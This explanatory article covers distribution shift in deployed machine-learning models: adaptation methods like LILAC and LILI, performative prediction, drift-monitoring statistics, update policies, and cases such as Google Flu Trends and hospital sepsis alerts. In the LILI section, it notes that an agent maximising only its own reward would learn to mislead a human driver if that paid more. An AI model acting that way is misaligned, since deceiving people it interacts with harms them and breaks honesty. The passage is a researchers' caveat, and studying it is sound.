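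2. A decoder uses z to predict the result and reward of each action in that episode, so z has to capture what was different about it.
3. A recurrent network learns to predict each episode's z from the earlier ones.
4. The agent learns a policy that takes z as an extra input, using all stored episodes.
5. Before the next episode, the recurrent network forecasts z, and the policy acts on the forecast.

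The first three steps maximize, over all past episodes i,

Σᵢ [Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ; zⁱ) − KL(q(zⁱ | τⁱ) ‖ p(zⁱ | zⁱ⁻¹))].

The first term rewards accurate predictions of what happened in the episode. The KL term penalizes the difference between the estimate of z after the episode and the forecast made before it. This penalty trains the forecast and also favors descriptions of the environment that are easy to forecast.

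In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target it couldn't see, which moved 0.5 radians around a circle of radius 0.1 after each episode. An arm that always goes to the circle's center ends up 0.1 from the target. Going to the target's previous position reduces the distance to about 0.05, and a perfect forecast reduces it to zero. Soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that LILAC builds on, settled on a kind of average behavior because it learned from old and new episodes together.

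LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three other algorithms in this task and in three more, one with changing wind and target speeds, one with changing loads, and one in an open world without resets. It performed about the same whether the target moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians per episode. One policy covers all values of z, so the agent doesn't need to relearn anything when conditions change quickly, as long as the new conditions resemble ones it has met before. With a fixed target, LILAC did as well as soft actor-critic.

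These results come from simulations with simple patterns of change and three training runs per method. Finn names predictability as the key assumption, and the moving target is completely predictable. LILAC also assumes that conditions stay the same within an episode, and it uses one forecast throughout. If the wind turned halfway through, the agent would keep acting on the old forecast. Xie and colleagues suggest updating z during the episode to improve its estimates.

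### Other agents that respond

The wind does not depend on what the agent does, but another person or robot may change its behavior in response. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, extend the idea to this case in a method called LILI. Here z is the other agent's strategy, and it changes according to

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f(· | zⁱ, τⁱ),

where τⁱ is everything that happened in the last interaction, including the learning agent's own actions. In LILAC, the next z depends only on earlier values of z.

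This dependence gives the agent a reason to influence the other's strategy as well as predict it. The researchers give the example of an autonomous car that needs to slow the traffic behind it near roadworks. A driver who meets it every day may follow it, or may start to overtake it after some unexplained braking. Suppose hard braking earns the car a reward of 10 today but nothing on later days, because the driver now overtakes, while gentle braking earns 6 every day. A car that maximizes the reward of each interaction separately will brake hard. A car that maximizes the total over all days, with each day's reward weighted at 90% of the previous day's, will brake gently, because that is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. LILI trains the agent to maximize this kind of discounted total and has no separate reward for influencing anyone.

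In the physical experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. After each shot, the opponent changed its aim to avoid the place where the learning robot had last blocked. A robot that learns this rule can predict the next shot and choose its blocks so that later shots go where it defends best.

The robot learned to influence its opponent this way. Here and in four simulated environments, LILI outperformed the alternatives, including soft actor-critic with no representation of the other agent's strategy.

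Xie and colleagues note that their method requires other agents to have predictable strategies, which may not hold if those agents are also learning by reinforcement. The training objective also contains only the learning agent's own reward, so although it can favor building trust with a driver, as in their example, it would also favor misleading the driver if that earned more reward.

### Performative shift

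A model that only makes predictions can also change its future data, if people act on what it predicts. This is performative shift. Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of it in *Performative Prediction* in 2020. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results when a model with parameters θ is in use. A model θ* is performatively stable if it minimizes the expected loss on the data that it causes itself:

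θ* minimizes, over θ, the expected loss of θ under D(θ*).

Retraining a stable model on new data leaves it unchanged. It doesn't follow that retraining will lead to such a model.

Suppose a shop advertises a product in proportion to its sales forecast, and average sales are 10 plus half the forecast. With a forecast of 0, the shop sells 10. Retraining on these sales raises the forecast to 10, which raises sales to 15. The next forecasts are 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. At a forecast of 20, average sales are 10 + 20/2 = 20, so the model is stable under retraining. Someone who looked only at the sales figures might think the market was growing, although the forecasts and the advertising caused all of the growth.

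Each round halves the distance to 20 because sales respond to half of any change in the forecast. The general condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the parameters. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ as the parameters change, and β limits how fast its slope can change when either the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

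ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For the squared loss in the shop example, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, which holds because ε is 0.5.

If sales were instead 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, retraining would give ever larger forecasts of 10, 25, 47.5 and so on. Predictions can also reduce the outcome they predict, as when drivers avoid a road because an app predicts a traffic jam. If the delay is 10 minutes minus the predicted delay, retraining from a prediction of 10 alternates between 0 and 10 forever, even though 5 would be correct.

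A developer who knows how people respond to the forecast can skip the intermediate rounds. In the shop example, the first two rounds show sales of 10 at a forecast of 0 and sales of 15 at a forecast of 10. If sales respond linearly, the slope is 0.5, and solving x = 10 + x/2 gives a forecast of 20. The developer is then anticipating a shift that the model itself will cause. Real sales also vary for other reasons, so estimating the slope reliably may require deliberately changing the forecast or the advertising.

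Stability doesn't guarantee the lowest possible loss either. Suppose the variance of sales equals the forecast, so that heavier advertising makes sales less predictable. The expected squared error at a forecast x is then (10 − x/2)² + x, which is 20 at the stable point but 19 at a forecast of 18. Ordinary retraining would move away from 18, because average sales at that forecast are 19. To find the better forecast, training must account for the model's effect on the data.

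### Hospital models that change their own data

When a hospital alert prevents deaths, the resulting records can make the alert look unnecessary. Suppose 40% of patients with certain test results would die under ordinary care, and an alert, given when the predicted risk is above 30%, leads to treatment that reduces this to 20%. At first the model correctly predicts 40%, doctors treat these patients, and the records show a death rate of 20%. A model retrained on these records predicts 20% and gives no alert, so the death rate returns to 40%. The next round of retraining restores the alert. No prediction is stable here, because a small change in the predicted risk around 30% shifts the death rate between 40% and 20%.

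Akhil Vaid and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and the University of Michigan studied such effects in a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes their conclusion as that medical models can be "victims of their own success". The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission to intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* gives the results for three scenarios:

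| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model of mortality and retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model of kidney injury, then trains a new model of mortality | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

If the mortality model's specificity started at 80%, a relative loss of 9–39% would leave it between 49% and 73%. The share of surviving patients with a false alarm would rise from 20% to between 27% and 51%.

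The second scenario shows that one model's predictions can make another model less accurate. If doctors respond to kidney alerts and prevent some deaths, the records make early signs of kidney trouble look less dangerous than they would be without treatment. A new mortality model learns from those records, even if its developers have never heard of the kidney model.

Because the ranges are wide, the simulation is better evidence that the problem can be serious than of how serious it will be in a particular hospital. The effect must depend on how often doctors follow the alerts and how well the treatment works. If doctors ignored every alert, the predictions would not change the records.

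Retraining on recent data, the strongest simple baseline in the tests over time, can therefore worsen a model that has helped to produce those data. Vaid and colleagues recommend simulating the planned updates separately for each hospital before using a model there, and recording how and when predictions influence treatment. Without such a record, a developer can't tell whether a patient survived because the risk was low or because an alert led to treatment. According to ACP Internist, the researchers also warn that electronic health records may be unsuitable for training models. An editorial published with the study compares the problem to the collapse of language models trained repeatedly on their own output.

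## Monitoring a deployed model and deciding when to update it

Updating a model too late leaves its errors in place, but updating it too readily may waste effort or, as with the hospital alerts, make the model worse. Operators need evidence from the model's use to decide when to update, and plans for collecting that evidence are rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

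### Signals in order of arrival

Staff often know about a change before it appears in the data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give hospital examples such as a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, a new edition of the diagnosis codes, or a software update that alters the definition of a variable. They recommend that a hospital committee check the affected models when such a change is coming, and that clinicians have an easy way to report predictions that look wrong.

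The data then arrive in roughly this order:

| Signal | Arrival | Usual test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Compare recent inputs with a reference sample | Concept shift, and whether a change does harm |
| Predictions | At once | Compare alert rates or the spread of scores | Errors that cancel out |
| Estimated accuracy | After a batch of cases | Convert the model's confidence into an expected accuracy | Concept shift |
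| True labels | Days to years later | Compare the error rate with a limit | Cases that never get a label, and harm that treatment prevented |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is commonly used for a single numerical feature. For every value, it compares the share of cases at or below that value in the two samples, and the largest gap is the test statistic. With 1,000 cases in each sample, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points raises an alarm at the 5% level.

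Tests that check one feature at a time miss changes in the relationships between features. If a software fault attached each patient's blood pressure to someone else's record, the distribution of blood pressures would stay the same. A classifier trained to tell old records from new ones could detect this fault. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole distributions, could also detect it, and Dolin and colleagues list it as effective for data with many features.

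A prediction combines all the inputs into one number, weighted by how much the model relies on each, so monitoring predictions filters out many irrelevant changes. But the alert rate can stay at 10% while the model flags the wrong patients, because each newly missed case offsets a new false alarm.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose an operator tests 50 stable, independent features for drift at the 5% level. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The operator will therefore get at least one false alarm about 92% of the time.

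Testing each feature at the 0.1% level instead brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with 1,000 cases per sample then needs a gap of almost 9 points to raise an alarm. Dolin and colleagues also point to procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict and lets an operator detect smaller changes.

Repeating the tests also makes false alarms more likely. An operator who runs the corrected set of tests on fresh data every week has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and a 93% chance of at least one in a year.

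Large samples trigger alarms over differences that are real but too small to matter. If each sample has a million cases, a gap of 0.2 points is enough to trigger an alarm, and few operators would want to retrain a model over that. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose following any alarm about the data with a second test, which checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ. The operator sets τ at the smallest drop that matters in practice.

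Suppose accuracy was 90% and the tolerance τ is 3 points. If accuracy on a sample of 500 new labels is 85%, the drop exceeds τ by 2 points, but the standard error is 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain the excess. With 2,000 labels the standard error is 0.8 points, and the same result would justify an alarm.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary significance test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the operator checks the result once, at a time fixed in advance. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) introduces tests that an operator can check after every case and that ignore benign shifts. They use confidence sequences, which are ranges that have, say, a 95% probability of containing the true value at every moment. Schirmer and colleagues extended this approach to models that adapt themselves.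 Both alarms go off when the error rate is almost certainly above the original rate plus a tolerance.

An imaginary bet shows how a guarantee can survive constant checking. Suppose the operator tolerates an error rate of up to 15% and wants to detect a rise to 30%. The operator starts with one dollar, doubles it after every wrong prediction, and multiplies it by 0.824 after every right one. At an error rate of 15%, the average multiplier is

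0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 0.824 ≈ 1,

so the money doesn't grow on average. A theorem about fair bets puts the chance that it ever reaches $20 at no more than 1 in 20. An alarm at $20 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% over the model's whole life. If the error rate is really 30%, the money typically reaches $20 after about 42 labeled cases.

The same bet would tend to lose money at an error rate of 20%. A more cautious bet, with multipliers of 1.33 and 0.94, would detect that smaller rise, but only after about 330 cases. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method whose expected delay also shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

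Tests also differ in the period they cover. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the running test risk, the average expected loss since release. As with the alarm by Schirmer and colleagues, a long period of good performance can hide a recent failure. The backward method instead computes one range from the first case onwards and another from the latest case backwards, and raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap.

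Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts are an older tool for finding recent changes, and hospitals have used them to track the inputs of medical AI. The chart adds up how far each new value x exceeds its normal level μ, minus an allowance k, and never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Suppose a model's weekly error rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The operator sets k at 1 point and the alarm at a sum above 10. If the error rate rises to 13%, the sum grows by about 2 each week, and the alarm comes after about six weeks. A simpler rule that raises an alarm whenever a single week's rate exceeds 16% would take 15 weeks on average, because a rate that high is still unusual. If the weekly rates are independent and follow a bell curve, the CUSUM chart also has slightly fewer false alarms, about one every 900 weeks compared with one every 740. Unlike the bet, the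 chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels may take months to arrive, but a classifier's confidence in each prediction is available immediately. The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average that confidence. If a model assigns an average probability of 85% to the classes it predicts, its estimated accuracy is 85%.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects for a model's overconfidence or underconfidence. If accuracy on labeled validation data is 90%, the operator finds the confidence threshold that 90% of the validation cases exceed, say 0.7. If 78% of new cases exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

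Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, work with logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The conversion discards information, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. ALSA places a set of anchors among the logits of the validation data. Each anchor has a position a, a strength p and a reach that depends on v, and contributes

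p · exp(−v² · dist(z, a)²)

to a new case with logits z. The method learns all three from validation cases that the model got right or wrong. It adds up the contributions, turns the sum into a probability that the prediction is right, and averages over all new cases. For a case far from every anchor, it assumes the accuracy of a random guess.

The table shows the average error of three such estimates in percentage points, using the main version of ALSA.

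| New data | Average confidence | ATC | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a recreation of CIFAR-10 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs | 9.5 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Amazon reviews, a changed mix of groups | 3.7 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Waterbirds, a changed mix of groups | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Handwritten digits in a new visual style | 13.3 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Office objects from other image sources | 38.7 | 41.6 | 7.8 |
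| Scientific papers from later years, average of four networks | 9.1 | 25.3 | 1.3 |

ALSA has the most consistent results, but an error of 7.8 points is too large to confirm that accuracy has stayed within a tolerance of 3 points. The operator also can't know which row of the table the next shift will resemble.

Average confidence may be useful for tracking changes in a model's accuracy even where it is useless as an estimate of that accuracy. For one of the four networks that classified scientific papers, it was off by 30 points, yet its correlation with true accuracy over the years was 0.85. ALSA was off by only 2 points, but its correlation was 0.46.

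All these methods fail under concept shift because they depend only on the model's outputs. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is 90% accurate, and a new rule then reverses the correct answer for a random 20% of cases. Accuracy falls to 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The inputs haven't changed, so the logits and all the estimates based on them stay the same.

A few recent labels can correct the estimate. Suppose a confidence method estimates a 12% error rate on 10,000 new cases. People then label a random 200 of them, and the method's estimates for those cases are 3 percentage points too low on average. The corrected estimate is 15%. Prediction-powered inference is based on this idea. The correction also works under concept shift, though its precision depends on the size of the labeled sample.

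### What true labels leave out

Labels collected after deployment can be misleading if the model influences which cases are labeled. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but not whether those it rejected would have. If the model starts to reject reliable applicants, the lender will not see this in the measured default rate.

In medicine, treatment that follows an alert also changes the labels. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates how this affects monitoring, using a published model of health records. The model's measured performance falls as clinicians treat flagged patients more often and as the treatment works better, even though the model predicts what would happen without treatment just as well as before. An operator who relied on the measured performance alone might replace a good model. A hospital can keep the record of treatment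 decisions that Vaid and colleagues recommend. It can also run a model at a new site before showing clinicians its output, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest, to get a baseline that the model's alerts have not affected.

### Whether the current choice is still good enough

A proven rise in errors doesn't show that an update would help. If cases have become harder, a new model may do no better. A much better model can also become available while the deployed model's performance stays the same.

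Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, published in August, test for this directly. Their method, RADAR, concerns decisions from an optimization, such as the boundaries of police districts. It estimates the gap

Δ = (expected cost of the current decision) − (lowest expected cost of any decision),

with both costs under present conditions, and raises an alarm if Δ exceeds a tolerance. Suppose a plan's cost rises from 100 to 130 because there are more emergency calls, but the best new plan would cost 128. The gap is 2, so a new plan would achieve little. If the cost stays at 100 while a new plan would cost 70, the gap is 30, although monitoring the cost would show nothing.

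Organizations rarely write down how they trade one goal against another, so RADAR first infers the weights on those goals that would have made the current decision the best one when it took effect. It then finds the best decision for half of the recent data and compares it with the current decision on the other half. The split prevents the new decision from looking good merely because it fits the data used to choose it.

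In one test, Zheng and colleagues used photographs of clothing, footwear and accessories as units of demand for shelf space. When they changed the kinds of clothing but not the demand for each product group, tests of the inputs raised an alarm in all 50 trials at the strongest setting shown, while RADAR did so in 6%. When a shift changed the best allocation but barely affected the cost of the current one, RADAR raised an alarm in 68% of trials, compared with 4% for a test of the cost alone.

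The researchers also tested RADAR on a real plan, using historical records. Atlanta's police department grouped its 78 beats into six zones in December 2011 and kept this plan until March 2019. RADAR first raised an alarm in June 2016, while a test for any change in the data raised one at every check. The 2019 plan reduced workload imbalance by 43% and response time to urgent calls by 5.8%, so a better plan was available by then. This is a single case, examined afterwards with a 20% tolerance that the researchers chose. The absence of an alarm is also inconclusive, because it can mean that the plan is adequate, that there are too few data, or that several sets of weights fit the original decision.

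An operator can check whether retraining would help by training a new model on recent labels and comparing it with the deployed model on other recent cases. If the deployed model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80% and the new model reaches only 81%, the cases have probably become harder to predict, and better inputs may help more than retraining.

### Weighing the cost of an update

Suppose each update costs C, and errors after an update cause losses that grow by g per month for every month since. Updating every T months then costs an average of

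C/T + gT/2

per month, which is lowest at T = √(2C/g). Take a model that handles 100,000 cases a month, with an error rate that rises by 0.1 points a month and a loss of $4 per error. The monthly loss then grows by $400 each month. If an update costs $20,000, the best interval is ten months, with an average cost of $4,000 a month. Monthly updates would cost $20,200 and updates every two years about $5,600. The formula assumes steady decline and an update that fully restores performance, so a sudden shift calls for an alarm as well as a schedule.

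Beyond some frequency, updating a model more often can stop improving its performance. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted admissions from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. The choice of measure also affected how well the original model appeared to hold up. Its AUROC was higher during those six years than on its training data, but its average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.4.

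Some organizations also want stable performance, for example because a change in a credit model's scores can force a lender to approve new cut-offs. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared four policies on 1.35 million loans, using yearly tests from 2010 to 2018. They assumed that retraining costs 5 units and that recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities, costs 1. They measured volatility as the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates.

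| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift crosses a threshold | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Rahman and Tabassum conclude that selective updates can give more stable performance than yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. The evidence for greater stability is weak, because the 95% intervals for volatility nearly coincide (0.026–0.069 for selective updates and 0.028–0.066 for yearly retraining) and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same nine years they used for evaluation. At their prices, one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7, not the reported 12, unless that figure includes the initial training. A loan can default years after the lender grants it,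 so complete labels would arrive later than the yearly schedule assumes.

Low volatility is also a poor goal by itself, since a model that performs equally badly every year has no volatility. The larger difference in the table is in AUROC, where one well-timed retraining achieved more than half the gain from nine retrainings. Yearly recalibration improved average calibration but made performance less steady, probably because each adjustment also fitted that year's chance variation.

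### Recalibrating, retraining, rolling back and withdrawing

| Action | When it fits | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | Some recent labels, or the new prevalence under label shift | Leaves a poor ranking as it is |
| Retrain | The ranking has become worse | Many recent labels that reflect the new relation | Can learn from records that the model itself has distorted |
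| Roll back | A recent update caused the fault | A stored earlier version, with its data processing | Does nothing about a change in the world |
| Withdraw | Errors do serious harm and no version is reliable | A procedure that staff can carry out without the model | Gives up the model's benefits |

Recalibration takes little work because it fits only a simple curve from old probabilities to new ones. If a model predicts a 20% risk for a group of patients and 10% of them fall ill, the curve maps 20% to 10%. The patients' ranking doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same. But the number of alerts can change a great deal if the alert threshold isn't adjusted too.

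Retraining can correct more, but the new model will make new mistakes. The operator should compare the two models on recent cases from every important group before release, and keep the old version available. Where errors are dangerous, the operator can withdraw the model first, since this takes minutes and gives them time to find the cause.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used 45 search queries to estimate what share of doctor visits in the United States were for influenza-like illness. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with official figures on data that the developers had held back from training. The developers couldn't have predicted the later failure from this correlation, because even estimates that are exactly double the true figures have a correlation of 1 with them.

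*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two large errors. Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and in the 2012–13 season it greatly overestimated flu levels and placed the peak three weeks too late. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention released true labels every week, with a short delay, and these showed that Google's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. A CUSUM chart of the weekly errors could have raised an alarm long before the problem made headlines in February 2013.

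The inputs alone could not have revealed the error, because a real epidemic also makes people search for flu. One likely cause of the error was that Google's search engine had begun to suggest related searches and show possible diagnoses for symptoms. These changes would increase flu searches without any increase in illness, which is a concept shift.

Google revised the Flu Trends model in 2009, 2013 and 2014, and ended the service in 2015. Frequent adaptation would have helped. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected each estimate with a regression on Google's estimates and the official figures from recent weeks, which reduced the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Anticipation would have been a strong alternative, since a forecast from earlier official figures and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.31 points,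 compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the official figures with Google's estimates reduced the error to 0.23 points.

### Sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from the software company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported getting too many.

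Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The change was clear in the model's predictions, and a chart of the alert rate would have shown it early, since the rate was already 15% two weeks after the first case.

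The meaning of the signal is less certain. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital's AI committee, write that the pandemic changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may therefore have been correct. But even correct alerts can overburden nurses, and procedures for bacterial sepsis may not suit patients with COVID-19.

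The model was also weaker than its vendor had reported. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an outside validation found an area under the curve of 63%, compared with the company's 76–83%. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis during the rest of their stay. A monitoring system that looked only for changes would have treated this poor performance as normal.

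Pessimism was the most useful strategy here, and pausing the alerts was a form of it. Adapting the model with labeled data would have meant waiting for sepsis labels from COVID-19 patients, which take time to collect. Adapting it to the unlabeled inputs would have been risky if the relation between the inputs and sepsis had changed. There was also no earlier coronavirus wave whose data could have been used to anticipate the shift.

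### Three risk models in two German hospitals

Model performance was more stable at other hospitals. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examines models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, with separate versions for a community hospital and a specialized heart and diabetes center. The researchers trained the models on older records and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. No model's AUROC changed significantly between years.

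Other signals did change at the community hospital:

| Condition | Patients with the condition, 2018 and 2021 | Patients with an alert, 2018 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 14.6%, 17.6% | 22.4%, 26.6% |
| Delirium | 2.2%, 2.6% | 10.8%, 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 1.7%, 1.7% | 11.9%, 17.2% |

For sepsis, that is 53 more alerts per 1,000 patients, with no increase in illness. Calibration curves, which require labels, also showed a shift for sepsis and delirium. The researchers link the additional alerts to a growing number of observations in each patient's record. The rise began before the pandemic, and the heart center had no similar trend.

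The study found no significant change in clinical usefulness, which it measured by net benefit:

net benefit = (true alerts)/N − (false alerts)/N × t/(1 − t),

where N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which an alert is worthwhile. At the hospital's sepsis threshold of 2.67%, one false alert counts about 1/36 as much as one detected case. The 53 additional alerts therefore cost as much as missing about 1.5 of the roughly 17 sepsis cases per 1,000 patients. Whether that is a fair price depends on how much work an alert causes. A nurse who has to respond to almost half as many alerts again might disagree with the formula.

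The study used past records rather than live predictions and could not establish whether an alert came before the illness began. Several of its researchers worked for the models' vendor. The results still suggest modest adaptation, such as recalibrating the model or raising the alert threshold. Anticipation might also have helped. The sepsis alert rate rose every year, from 11.9% to 13.1%, 14.7% and 17.2%, so the hospital could have adjusted the threshold before the next increase.

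### Rules on changing an approved model

A manufacturer of medical software may need new approval before it releases an improved model. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets it ask the FDA to authorize future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
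- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

A plan might allow yearly retraining on data from new hospitals, provided sensitivity stays above a stated minimum in every age group. If a retrained version meets this condition, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The plan does not cover versions that fail, or changes to the device's intended use. Such a plan suits gradual shifts that a manufacturer can foresee. It would have been less useful for the sepsis model in April 2020, when nobody had planned for a new disease.

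The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's life, under a documented monitoring plan. Organizations that use such a system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report risks. The provider generally has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for a system that continues to learn after release, changes the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

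These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a major update can change which rules an operator has to follow.
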